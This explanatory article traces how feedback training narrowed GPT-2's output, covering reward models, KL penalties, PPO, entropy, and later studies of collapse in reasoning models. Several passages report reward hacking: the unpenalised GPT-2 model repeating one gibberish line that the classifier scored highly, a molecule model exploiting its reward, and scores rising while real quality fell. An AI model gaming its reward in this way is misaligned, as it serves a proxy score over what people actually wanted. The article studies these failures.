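# How feedback training narrowed GPT-2 to one kind of output

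## What is the feedback loop, and what counts as collapse?

In feedback training, people or a program judge text that a language model has produced, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. In 2019, OpenAI researchers applied it to GPT-2, one of the company's language models. One tuned model then responded to unrelated prompts with the same string of words, and another wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent. It is not obvious how a procedure meant to improve a model's writing can remove nearly all of its variety.

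The evidence on such cases varies in strength, from a published paper with printed samples to a second-hand anecdote. GPT-2 is old and very small by the standards of 2026, but the training loop outlasted it. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes much the same steps at 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, and researchers are still publishing on the loss of variety in 2026.

### Probabilities, sampling and entropy

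A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and for any stretch of text it gives each one a probability of coming next. A program generates text by sampling, which means drawing one token at random according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. Two runs on the same prompt will therefore normally differ. The probability of a whole continuation y after a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a language model defines a probability distribution over texts. Collapse is a change in that distribution, so a single sample cannot establish it, however odd the sample is.

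The network gives each token a raw score called a logit. The probability of a token is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of the exponentials for all tokens. Temperature, written T, is a number that divides the logits before this calculation. Lowering it shifts probability towards the tokens that were already most likely. For example, three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 1, and about 0.77, 0.18 and 0.04 at T = 0.7.

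Entropy puts a number on how spread out the probabilities are:

H = −Σ p log p

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. The three tokens above have an entropy of 0.83 nats at T = 1 and 0.65 at T = 0.7. Three equally likely tokens would have the maximum entropy, log 3 (about 1.10 nats), and a model that always gave the same token would have an entropy of zero.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, starting with a version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) in February, then one with 355 million in May, and later one with 774 million. Older texts call the smallest version 117M because OpenAI miscounted its parameters, as it later acknowledged. The main experiments with human feedback used the 774M version. Tests with an artificial reward used the 124M version, and OpenAI's public code for the experiments runs only on that size.

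Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on narrower material. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), the main source on the GPT-2 cases, describes two rounds of it for the writing tasks. The first is ordinary fine-tuning on BookCorpus, a collection of books, without human judgments, and it produces the base model, ρ. The second is the feedback training, which starts from an exact copy of ρ and changes the copy. That copy is the tuned model, π, which the papers call the policy.

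Lowering the temperature removed some of the base model's variety before any human expressed a preference. Ziegler and colleagues divided the model's logits by 0.7 for the writing tasks and for summaries of Reddit posts, and by 0.5 for summaries of news articles. They then used the sharpened model as ρ.

### From a labeler's choice to a reward

Ziegler and colleagues used four tasks. In two of them, the model continued an excerpt from a book, and labelers looked for "positive and happy" text in one (the sentiment task) and vivid physical description in the other. The other two tasks were to summarize Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They also ran a mock version of the sentiment task, in which a classifier trained on Amazon reviews replaced the human labelers.

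The loop begins with a prompt, which for the writing tasks was an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens. The base model produced four continuations of 24 tokens each, and a labeler hired through Scale AI picked the best. Choosing among four let the labeler read the prompt once for several comparisons. An earlier version had asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but good labelers used the scale differently and their scores drifted as the model changed. Choices were also noisy. Two of the paper's authors picked the same best continuation about 60% of the time, against 25% for random picking, and agreement involving the hired labelers was between 38% and 46%.

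Human choices are far too slow to guide millions of training steps, so the researchers fitted a second network to predict them. This reward model, r, takes a prompt together with a continuation and returns one number. It starts as a copy of the base model with a new, random final layer. If x is the prompt, y₀ to y₃ are the four continuations and y_b is the one the labeler chose, the loss to minimise is

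loss(r) = −E[ log( exp r(x, y_b) / Σᵢ exp r(x, yᵢ) ) ]

where E stands for the average over all labeled examples. (The paper prints the formula without the minus sign; in that form it is a quantity to maximise.) The fraction is the probability that the reward model assigns to the labeler's actual choice. If all four continuations have the same score, the fraction is 0.25 and the loss 1.39. If the chosen one scores one unit above the other three, the fraction rises to 0.48 and the loss falls to 0.74. At three units it is 0.87, with a loss of 0.14.

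Adding the same amount to all four scores doesn't change this loss, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ziegler and colleagues shifted and rescaled the scores until text from the base model had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A text with a score of 2 is therefore two standard deviations better than the base model's average, by the reward model's estimate.

### Training against the reward

The next step is reinforcement learning, a family of methods that make actions more or less likely according to a number received afterwards. Here the action is a continuation, and the number is

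R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

The first term is the reward model's score. The second is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(π, ρ) = Σ π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

The sum runs over all possible continuations and equals the average of the logarithm in R over text the tuned model generates. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty for a given distance. Since the labelers judged only style, Ziegler and colleagues relied on this penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

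KL divergence and entropy are easy to confuse. Suppose that only three continuations are possible and that the base model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If training swaps the first two, so that the tuned model gives 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the KL divergence is 0.63 nats but the entropy is unchanged. If training instead puts all the probability on the first continuation, entropy drops to zero but the KL divergence is just 0.36 nats. Total collapse can therefore produce a smaller KL divergence than a change of preference, if the model collapses onto a continuation the base model already favoured. Collapsing onto the third continuation would produce a KL divergence of 2.30 nats.

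The program applies the penalty to each token separately. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a reconstruction of OpenAI's released code, illustrates this with the prompt "usually" and the three-token response ", he would". (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for the whole procedure.) After one update, the log-probabilities of the three tokens might differ from the base model's by −0.33, −0.04 and +0.64, for a total of about 0.26. With β at 0.15, the reconstruction's starting value, and a score of 0.4 from the reward model, the formula gives R = 0.4 − 0.15 × 0.26, or about 0.36. The program adds the score only at the last token, because the reward model judges the text as a whole.

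The algorithm that turns R into changes in the network is PPO, Proximal Policy Optimization. For each token it needs an estimate of the advantage, A: how much better things turned out than the network expected at that point. Tokens with a positive advantage should become more likely. A large jump on the strength of one batch of samples is risky, however, and *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), where the method first appeared, deals with that by clipping. Let q be the token's probability under the network being updated, divided by its probability just before the update. PPO then maximises the average of

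min( q·A, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where the clip function holds q between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still gives the same formula as the standard one. OpenAI's code set ε to 0.2. A rewarded token with a probability of 5% therefore earns no further credit in that update once it passes 6%.

Clipping alone does not prevent collapse, because it limits only the change within one update. The KL penalty, by contrast, applies to the total distance from the base model. If a token's probability started at 5% and grew by a fifth at every update, it would pass 50% after thirteen updates. A training run for the writing tasks had time for far more, with 2 million episodes (each a prompt with one continuation) split into about 1,950 batches of 1,024, and several passes over each batch.

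The main writing models had 5,000 human choices for those 2 million episodes, or one for every 400. The main summarization models had 60,000, or one for every 33. Almost all the feedback the tuned model received was therefore the reward model's extrapolation from a small set of examples. The researchers also set one rule by hand. Because they wanted labelers to see something like complete sentences, they gave a score of −1 to any continuation with no period between its 16th and 24th tokens, whatever its merits.

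On the writing tasks, the loop worked as its designers intended. Labelers preferred the tuned model's continuations to the base model's 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for description. These labelers came from the same pool whose choices had trained the reward model, and Ziegler and colleagues caution that such a result confirms that the model fits the labelers' judgments but doesn't show that those judgments capture what matters.

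### Labels before or during training

In offline collection, labelers choose only among samples from the base model, and they finish before reinforcement learning begins. As training changes the model, it starts to produce kinds of text that the labelers never judged, and the reward model can make large errors when scoring them. Training may then keep raising the score while the quality it is meant to measure falls, which is called over-optimization.

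Online collection is meant to keep the reward model up to date. Labelers go on judging text from the tuned model while it trains, and the researchers periodically fit the reward model again on everything collected so far. Ziegler and colleagues did this 19 times after the initial fit, and they front-loaded the schedule. The number of labels due by episode n was

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀)(1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²)

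with N₀ the number in hand at the start and N the final total. Halfway through training, three quarters of the additional labels were due. The arrangement was laborious, since a fault in any part stopped the whole run. In its own account, OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) puts the usual delay between producing a sample and getting a label back at about 30 minutes, which left little time to check the labelers' work.

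The benefit of online training depended on the task. With 5,000 labels, labelers split 50 to 50 between continuations from online and offline training on sentiment, and 52 to 48 on description. For summaries, they preferred the online model 65% of the time on news articles and 64% on Reddit posts, according to the paper's table of results, though its introduction gives 71% for the Reddit posts. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that much of a similar gap in automatic scores may be noise, because training runs vary and repeating them with human labelers is expensive.

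### Four outcomes under one name

Recent papers mostly use the term "mode collapse", where a mode is a peak in a probability distribution. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) applies the term when a tuned model concentrates on a few high-reward responses and suppresses others that are equally valid. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes convergence to a low-entropy distribution over a small region of possible outputs, and warns that scoring outputs one at a time will not reveal it, since each may score well. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) surveys earlier findings and uses the term to cover reduced diversity, repetitive text and narrow styles or meanings.

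Some loss of variety is harmless, such as when a model stops giving wrong answers to a sum. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) therefore separate the variety lost when incorrect outputs disappear from the narrowing that remains among correct ones. Even when useful variety is lost, "collapse" can mean at least four outcomes, which call for different evidence.

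A tuned model may give the same string whatever the prompt. This is the easiest case to recognise, because the outputs for unrelated prompts match. Low entropy on a single prompt would not be enough to show it, since a model can give one fixed answer to each question and still answer every question differently. The string that GPT-2 settled on was also gibberish, although the classifier that supplied the reward scored it as highly positive. This output fits the definition in *Forty Shades of Blue* badly, because that definition assumes the responses are good.

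Repetition within a single text is a separate problem that can arise without feedback training. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) compares ways of generating text from a language model. Beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation rather than sampling tokens at random, got stuck in a loop. Sampling from only the most likely tokens at a temperature of 0.7 also became repetitive in the paper's example. Ziegler and colleagues used the same temperature for their writing tasks but did not restrict the choice of tokens. A looping sample from a tuned model is therefore weak evidence that feedback training caused the loop. One would first have to check what the base model does at the same settings and whether different prompts lead to different loops.

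A model can also collapse by writing fluently, in varied words, but always about the same thing, as in the run that produced only explicit text. A program that counts distinct words or phrases could miss this kind of collapse entirely. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 responses to each prompt from versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, before and after its later training. On story prompts, one version's score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. They call the collapse "semantic, not lexical". Their measurements compare responses to the same prompt, whereas the GPT-2 run kept its theme across different prompts, so the two cases are not equivalent. The Olmo 3 results still show that variety of wording can rise while variety of meaning falls.

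The summarization models of 2019 learned to find suitable sentences in the source and copy them. Their summaries differed from one article to the next in both words and subject, and Ziegler and colleagues found very little repetition within a summary, so comparing the summaries with one another would reveal nothing unusual. The sameness is in how the models turned articles into summaries, and it becomes visible only when someone checks the summaries against the articles. Copying also kept most of the summaries accurate, so it is less obviously a failure than gibberish, though the paper describes a model that "degenerated to copying".

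## Why does training on reward alone end in one string?

### The same gibberish for every prompt

The clearest record of a collapse onto one string is a table of samples in the appendix to the 2019 paper. Ziegler and colleagues removed the KL penalty from the mock sentiment task, where a review classifier supplies the reward, and printed two continuations for each of three book excerpts. The excerpts are about a woman's love for a generous man, an argument over someone's clothes, and a person who may have missed an aircraft that exploded. The base model continued all three in more or less ordinary English. The tuned model produced the same line all six times: "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

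If the printed samples are random draws, six matching samples are enough to show that the model usually produced this line. A model that produced it only 60% of the time would have a less than 5% chance of producing it in all six.

The reward was the classifier's log odds, the logarithm of the probability that a review is positive divided by the probability that it is negative. The tuned model reached a mean of about +8.0, which corresponds to odds of nearly 3,000 to 1, or a probability of 99.97%. Log odds have no upper limit, so the model could still gain reward even when the classifier was almost certain. The classifier had learned only to separate positive reviews from negative ones, so incoherence alone would not necessarily lower the reward.

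Ziegler and colleagues also tried an entropy bonus, a term added to the reward that grows with the entropy of the model's output. They set a target of 30 nats, which corresponds to about ten trillion equally likely texts if the target applies to whole continuations. The samples now differed in their strings of adverbs and occasional names (Liam, Chloe), but they were still gibberish, and all six contained the words "Love this ride instantly". The mean score was again about +8.0.

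A short calculation explains why the bonus restored some variety but no sense. Let π_i be the probability of output i, r_i its reward and α the strength of the bonus. The distribution that maximises the average reward plus α times the entropy has the form

π_i ∝ exp( r_i / α )

Outputs with equal rewards get equal probabilities, so one string can no longer take all the probability. But the formula doesn't include fluency, so with α at 1, a gibberish string that scores 8 is about 400 times as likely as a fluent sentence that scores 2. Variety and fluency therefore need separate terms. The KL penalty contains both, an entropy bonus for variety and a term for fluency that favours text with high probability under the base model.

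That penalty came from earlier work on music. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) started from a network that predicts the next note of a melody and used reinforcement learning to teach it rules of composition, such as staying in key. One version added only half of the penalty to the reward, the log-probability of each note under the original network. This favours melodies that resemble real ones, but without an entropy term the optimum is deterministic, with one best note in each situation. Subtracting the log-probability under the tuned network as well gives the full KL penalty, and the optimum is then no longer deterministic.

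In practice, omitting the term did little harm to the music. Jaques and colleagues sampled notes from a softmax (the exponential formula that turns logits into probabilities) instead of always picking the best one, and listeners liked these melodies about as much as those from the better of the two KL versions. Removing the original network from the reward had a larger effect. The average log-probability of the tuned network's notes under the original one fell to −3.65, about what random choice among the 38 actions would give. The same team also trained models to generate molecules, written as strings of characters. One model exploited the reward by repeating the letter N or writing long rows of carbon atoms, and the researchers had to add penalties against such strings.

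### Why one output is enough for the maximum

For a single prompt, the average reward is

J = Σ π_i r_i

The average reward J is linear in the probabilities. It is a weighted average of the rewards, so it can't exceed the largest of them, and a model reaches that maximum by always giving the best output. If only one output is best, any probability placed elsewhere lowers J. The optimum of ordinary fine-tuning on examples instead reproduces the frequencies in the training data, as Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) show in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*. If a third of the examples continue in a certain way, the model should continue that way a third of the time. Maximizing average reward doesn't require the model to preserve any of this variety.

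Linearity doesn't fully explain the GPT-2 result, though. When several outputs tie for best, every mixture of them has the same J, so a varied model does as well as a fixed one. GPT-2 seems to have been close to such a tie, since the varied gibberish and the fixed gibberish both scored around +8.0. Yet the run without a bonus still ended in one line, which suggests that the collapse was partly due to the way training moves the probabilities.

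Linearity also doesn't explain why the line was the same for every excerpt. The classifier scored each continuation together with its excerpt, so the best continuation could have differed from one excerpt to the next. A plausible explanation is that the same network handles every excerpt, so an update made after one also changes what the model writes after others. If a line scores highly after any excerpt, the network can produce it without using the excerpt at all. Ziegler and colleagues did not test this explanation.

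### How equal rewards produce unequal growth

Training changes logits, and the probabilities follow. Write z_i for the logit of output i. Raising z_i slightly raises π_i at the rate π_i(1 − π_i) and lowers every other π_j at the rate π_i π_j. Adding up the effects on the average reward gives

∂J/∂z_i = π_i r_i − π_i Σ π_j r_j = π_i (r_i − J)

The factor (r_i − J) is positive for outputs with above-average reward. The factor π_i makes an output's gain proportional to how likely it already is. GPT-2 has logits for tokens rather than whole texts, but the formula also holds at each position if r_i is the average reward that follows token i.

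Suppose outputs A, B and C have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A and B get a reward of 1 and C gets 0, so the expected reward J is 0.9. The table shows the gradient for each logit and the probabilities after repeated exact gradient steps of size 1.

| Output | Reward | Probability at start | Gradient at start | After 1 step | After 60 steps | After 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.600 | 0.06 | 0.614 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
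| B | 1 | 0.300 | 0.03 | 0.298 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| C | 0 | 0.100 | −0.09 | 0.088 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

A and B both earn full reward, but A's logit grows twice as fast because A started out twice as likely. At the first step, B's probability falls slightly even though its logit rises. By the time C has almost disappeared, A is about ten times as likely as B.

The process also slows down as C becomes rare, because J approaches 1 and every gradient shrinks. Each further tenfold reduction in C's probability takes about ten times as many steps. If C had no probability, the gradients would be zero and the probabilities of A and B would stop changing. Exact gradients therefore favour the more likely of two equally rewarded outputs, but they take a very long time to eliminate the other.

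### What chance adds

Real training runs estimate the gradient from samples, and the estimates are noisy. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method (the family that includes PPO), draws an output and changes its log-probability in proportion to r − b, where r is the output's reward and b, the baseline, is an estimate of the reward to expect. For any fixed b, the update equals the exact gradient on average, but a single update can be far from it.

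If a model has only two possible outputs, A and B, each with a probability of 0.5 and a reward of 1, the exact gradient is zero. But with no baseline and a step size of 1, an update from one sample raises the sampled output's logit by 0.5 and lowers the other's by 0.5. The probabilities become 0.73 and 0.27, and entropy falls from 0.69 nats to 0.58. Entropy falls by the same amount whichever output is sampled, and that output is then more likely to be sampled again.

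A good baseline prevents this. If every available output earns a reward of 1 and b is also 1, then r − b is zero and nothing changes. Nothing changes either if one output already has all the probability. If b is 0.9, the probabilities move only to about 0.525 and 0.475, and entropy falls by about a thousandth of a nat. Large batches also help, because updates in opposite directions partly cancel. PPO relies on a learned estimate of the expected reward, which is rarely exact, so small losses can accumulate over two million episodes.

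Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this result for rewards of 1 and 0, without a baseline or a KL penalty. They show that once a model has stopped making mistakes, its logits stay the same on average, but its average distance from an even spread over the correct choices can never shrink. This distance rises with the logarithm of the softmax's denominator, which is the sum of the exponentials of the logits. That logarithm is a convex function of the logits, so random changes that cancel out in the logits still tend to raise both it and the distance.

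They also trained a one-layer network to find routes through a graph with 100 nodes. Policy-gradient training without a KL penalty reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs of start and destination. The number of distinct correct routes then kept falling until the network gave only one route for each pair. Its accuracy on new pairs also declined as variety fell. This outcome is milder than GPT-2's because different pairs still received different routes.

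On the same task, Q-learning, which estimates the value of each possible step, kept a variety of correct routes when it was rewarded for individual steps. In the accompanying proof, all valid next steps converge to the same logit. So rewarding correct answers does not have to remove variety, and the update rule matters too. The comparison is imperfect, because Q-learning failed almost completely when it was rewarded only for the finished route.

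### Sharpening in translation models

*On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen, Fox and colleagues, 2019) tested the effect of a reward that carries no information. It applied one REINFORCE step to each of 10,000 next-token distributions derived from a translation model, with a reward of 1 for every token. The average entropy fell from 2.9 to 2.85. The expected update was zero, so the decline came from sampling noise, as in the example with A and B.

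Choshen and colleagues then trained a full German-to-English system on BLEU, a score for overlap with a reference translation. The average entropy of its next-token distributions fell from 3.45 to 2.82, and its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a constant reward of 1, the system reached 30.72. So most of the apparent benefit of the reward may have come from a sharper distribution. When they subtracted a baseline to bring the average reward to zero, the system learned nothing. This surprised them, because centred rewards normally speed up REINFORCE.

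A later reply, *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021), agrees that this kind of training concentrates probability, which is what matters for collapse, but disputes the role of that concentration in improving translations. All the policy-gradient variants it tested generally made the distributions more peaked. Rescaling the reward, however, raised BLEU without making the distributions more peaked than standard training did.

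Sharpening can favor an output that is not the best. In another simulation, Choshen and colleagues gave one target token a reward of 2, the ten tokens that were most likely at the start a reward of 1, and all others a reward of 0. Within 100,000 steps, entropy fell from 3 to about 0.001, so the model was practically deterministic. But the target became the most likely token in that time only if it had started in second place. Targets that started below fourth place hardly moved even after a million steps. The factor π_i in the gradient explains this, because a rare token is seldom sampled and each reward for a common token makes the rare one rarer.

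GPT-2's gibberish doesn't fit this account well. "These These These" can hardly have been among the base model's likely continuations, yet training still produced it. The reward may explain the difference. The translation simulation singled out one token from more than 30,000, whereas the sentiment classifier gave every continuation a graded score, so GPT-2's output could score higher one word at a time and end up very different from what it was at the start.

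### Falling entropy in reasoning models

Interest in these dynamics revived in 2025 with reasoning models, which developers train on problems whose answers a program can check. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern across many runs that took no measures to preserve entropy: entropy dropped sharply early in training, and performance then levelled off.

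Their theory connects the drop to a covariance, a measure of whether two quantities rise and fall together. For a small update,

change in H ≈ −Cov( log π_i , Δz_i )

where Δz_i is the change in a logit and each output counts in proportion to its probability. Entropy falls when training raises the logits of outputs that are already likely. In the example with A, B and C, the covariance at the first step is 0.024, and entropy falls from 0.898 to 0.874 nats.

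If only C earned the reward, all three gradients would change sign and entropy would rise to 0.922. It would keep rising only until C became one of the more likely choices. Entropy can therefore rise for a while and still eventually collapse. In the runs that Cui and colleagues studied, the covariance stayed positive for most of training, which means that training mainly rewarded choices that were already likely.

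They also fitted a curve to the relation between entropy and performance R on the test problems:

R = −a exp(H) + b

Here a and b are fitted constants. Performance rises as entropy falls, reaching its ceiling of b − a at zero entropy. On this curve, lowering entropy from 1 nat to 0.5 gains about 1.07a, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0 gains only about 0.65a. The relation is empirical and describes runs without intervention, so it does not show that losing entropy causes the improvement.

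Cui and colleagues got more direct evidence by restricting updates on the tokens with the highest covariance. According to verl's *Recipe*, the documentation for a training library that includes their method, this beat GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) by 2.0% on average for a model with 7 billion parameters and by 6.4% for one with 32 billion. GRPO is a common training method that uses the average reward of several answers to the same question as its baseline. The gains suggest that the lost entropy had been useful, although benchmark scores alone are weak evidence of how varied the answers were.

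Entropy also falls in training without reinforcement learning, and *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) treats the fall as the general result of training a model to convergence. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) lists the clipping threshold, the number of updates on data already collected and the diversity of the training problems among the main influences on how fast entropy falls.

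Clipping lets likely tokens gain more than unlikely ones, because PPO limits each update in proportion to a token's probability. With the usual limit of 20%, a rewarded token at 60% can gain 12 percentage points before clipping stops the reward from pushing it higher, but one at 1% can gain only 0.2. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes remedies including Clip-Higher, which raises the upper limit so that unlikely but successful tokens can gain probability faster. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) lists the balance between positive and negative samples as another setting that researchers have tried to adjust. The GPT-2 runs used the ordinary clipping limit and made four passes over each batch. Without the KL penalty, nothing counteracted their loss of entropy unless the researchers added an entropy bonus.

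## Does a penalty for leaving ordinary text prevent collapse?

The GPT-2 run that ended in one line of gibberish had no KL penalty. With the penalty, the model wrote fluent sentences that differed from one excerpt to the next, so the penalty prevents the most obvious form of collapse. It may not stop a fluent model from always writing about the same thing, depending on the strength of the penalty, β, and how often the base model already writes about that thing. Both effects can be calculated because the ideal result of training has an exact formula.

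### The ideal result of training

For one prompt x, training with the penalty maximises

J_β = Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) − β KL(π, ρ)

Now define a new distribution by multiplying each of the base model's probabilities by an exponential of the reward:

π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of ρ exp(r/β) over all continuations, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

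r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

If we put this in place of r in J_β, the base model's probabilities cancel and we get

J_β = β log Z(x) − β KL(π, π*)

Training can't change the first term. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible tuned model is π*. Ziegler and colleagues gave this formula for the optimum in 2019. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states the last identity in one line, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof of the result, which it describes as known from earlier work on control.

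The formula resembles the one for an entropy bonus, with the base model's probability as an extra factor that keeps gibberish out. The relation between any two continuations a and b is simpler still, because Z cancels:

π*(a) / π*(b) = ( ρ(a) / ρ(b) ) × exp( (r_a − r_b) / β )

Suppose 1% of the base model's continuations are about the sea, and the reward model scores these 3 units higher than all others. The odds of a continuation about the sea start at 1 to 99, and training multiplies them by exp(3/β).

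| β | Odds multiplied by | Sea stories at the optimum | KL from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 17% | 0.3 nats |
| 0.5 | 403 | 80% | 3.2 nats |
| 0.25 | about 163,000 | 99.9% | 4.6 nats |

Reducing β from 1 to 0.25 turns a noticeable preference into an almost complete collapse onto one theme. The stories could still be fluent and different from one another, because the penalty keeps equally rewarded sea stories as likely relative to one another as they were before training.

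*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) claims to prove that KL and entropy terms prevent mode collapse. The proof shows that the optimum gives every output a probability above zero if the base model does. Every output has a probability above zero in all three rows of the table, but in the last row all the other themes together make up only about one output in 1,600, so a nonzero probability is a very weak guarantee of variety.

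### How much a fixed theme costs

It is also possible to ignore β and ask what a model can do within a given KL divergence. If the base model writes on a theme with probability p, the cheapest way to write on it every time is to discard all other continuations and keep the remaining ones in their original proportions. Each of these then has 1/p times its former probability. The logarithm of the ratio is the same for all of them, so the KL divergence is

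KL(π, ρ) = −log p

A model that writes only on a theme found in 1% of the base model's continuations can have a KL divergence from the base model as low as 4.6 nats. Ziegler and colleagues set targets of 10 nats for the sentiment task and 6 nats for the description task. Since exp(10) is about 22,000 and exp(6) is about 400, the sentiment target allows a model to write only on a theme found in 1 in 22,000 of the base model's continuations, and the description target allows the same for a theme found in 1 in 400.

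Always writing one fixed string usually moves a model much further from the base model. If the base model gave each of the 24 tokens in a continuation a probability of one half, always writing that continuation would mean a divergence of 16.6 nats. To stay within 10 nats, the token probabilities would need a geometric mean of at least about 0.66, and few sentences in fiction are that predictable. A 10-nat target therefore rules out nearly all collapses onto one string, but it still allows a model to write fluently about the same theme every time.

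The penalty also depends on the prompt. A sea voyage is a likely continuation of a harbour scene but not of a courtroom scene, so a model that always writes about the sea would be penalised more after the courtroom scene. The target applies to the average over prompts, so low penalties on some prompts can offset high ones on others.

One of the sample tables in the 2019 paper gives an idea of how the sentiment model departed from ordinary text within what the penalty allowed. In the excerpt, three people walk up to the counter of a police station, where a senior constable is studying some papers. The base model's three continuations are a greeting, a question and a slightly confused reply. In all three of the tuned model's continuations, someone smiles. One man turns with a smile, the constable smiles as he stands up, and another man smiles and waves the visitors in. Three samples for one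 excerpt can't establish how narrow the model was, and smiling is a reasonable way to make a scene "positive and happy". But the samples fit the calculation, because they differ and read well yet share a feature that the base model's samples lack.

### Reward and distance in the GPT-2 runs

Ziegler and colleagues compared their trained models with the theoretical optimum, π*, on the mock sentiment task, using the 124M version of GPT-2. The reward in this task is a known function, so they could estimate the average reward of π*. They sampled many continuations from the base model, weighted each by exp(r/β) and calculated the weighted average reward. Repeating this for different values of β produced a curve of the best reward available at each KL divergence.

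After 2 million episodes, the length of the main runs, the trained models had clearly lower reward than the optimum at the same distance from the base model. Much longer training closed most of the gap. So the formula for π* describes where training leads, but a run may stop well before it gets there. Reward also kept rising with distance, while the text became less natural. The researchers couldn't follow the optimal curve to the largest distances because sampling took too much compute. For example, if the optimum were a theme 10 nats from the base model, only about one in 22,000 samples from the base model would belong to it.

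The average reward a model can reach at a given KL distance from the base model depends on how the scores are spread. If the base model's scores followed a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the optimum would have an average reward of √(2·KL), which is 3.5 at 6 nats and 4.5 at 10. Each further unit of reward would then require a larger increase in KL than the last. The penalty gives much weaker protection when the reward model has heavy-tailed errors, meaning that a few texts receive scores that are far too high.

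Setting β in advance did not fix the distance. Two runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, including the main writing models, the researchers therefore adjusted β during training:

e = clip( (KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2 )

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 e)

With a target of 10 nats, e is 0.1 at 11 nats, and β rises by 1%. At 8 nats or below, e is −0.2 and β falls by 2%, the largest change allowed in one step. Halving β would take about 35 such steps.

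This controller adjusts the penalty to move the model's KL divergence from the base model toward a target, whether the divergence is too high or too low. If a model has settled on a theme that gives a divergence of only 4.6 nats, the controller weakens the penalty because the model is still too close to the base model. It also can't distinguish a change of style from a loss of variety, since it uses only the total KL divergence. The summarization runs instead used a fixed β of 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. If two summaries are equally likely under the base model and one scores one unit higher, the optimal model at these values is about 22,000 times as likely to produce the higher-scoring summary for news articles, and about 3 × 10¹⁴ times as likely for Reddit posts.

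*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that, in practice, an explicit penalty often gives much the same outcome as stopping training once the model reaches a certain KL divergence. In the experiments it cites, the penalty raised the reward model's score at a given KL divergence but did not improve the quality the score was meant to measure.

### Bayesian inference and built-in collapse

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the penalty a more fundamental role. Bayesian inference multiplies a prior distribution by the strength of the evidence for each possibility, then rescales the result to get the posterior. The formula for π* has the same structure, with the base model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior.

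They argue that when a model is trained on reward alone, the objective itself causes the collapse, rather than poor exploration or a badly chosen reward. Collapse would remain the optimum even if training sampled every possible text equally often and the reward captured human preferences perfectly. In their view, the objective wrongly treats a language model as a device for choosing the best action, when its purpose is to produce a range of text.

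Adding the KL penalty turns the objective into matching a distribution, which Korbak and colleagues say explains how the method keeps the original model's fluency and diversity. As evidence, they note that reinforcement learning without a KL term degenerates, while Generative Distributional Control, which minimises a KL divergence but is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gives results comparable to training with the penalty. They conclude that feedback training succeeds because of distribution matching rather than reward maximisation.

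One of their examples is a dialogue system that must never curse. The target keeps every curse-free text at its original relative probability and gives all others zero probability. If 2% of the base model's texts contain a curse, the target diverges from the base model by only 0.02 nats and is almost as varied. But the same operation can keep only sea stories, and the result is just as much a Bayesian posterior. The Bayesian reading therefore doesn't guarantee variety by itself, because variety depends on what the evidence favours and how strongly.

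β sets that strength. Since exp(r/β) equals exp(r) raised to the power 1/β, a β of 0.25 has the same effect as counting the same piece of evidence four times, and a β of 0.001 as counting it a thousand times. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on such settings. They also mention a pattern that it had yet to explain: in other researchers' experiments, reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence throughout training. The bell-curve calculation above gives a square root too, but only for models that have reached the optimum.

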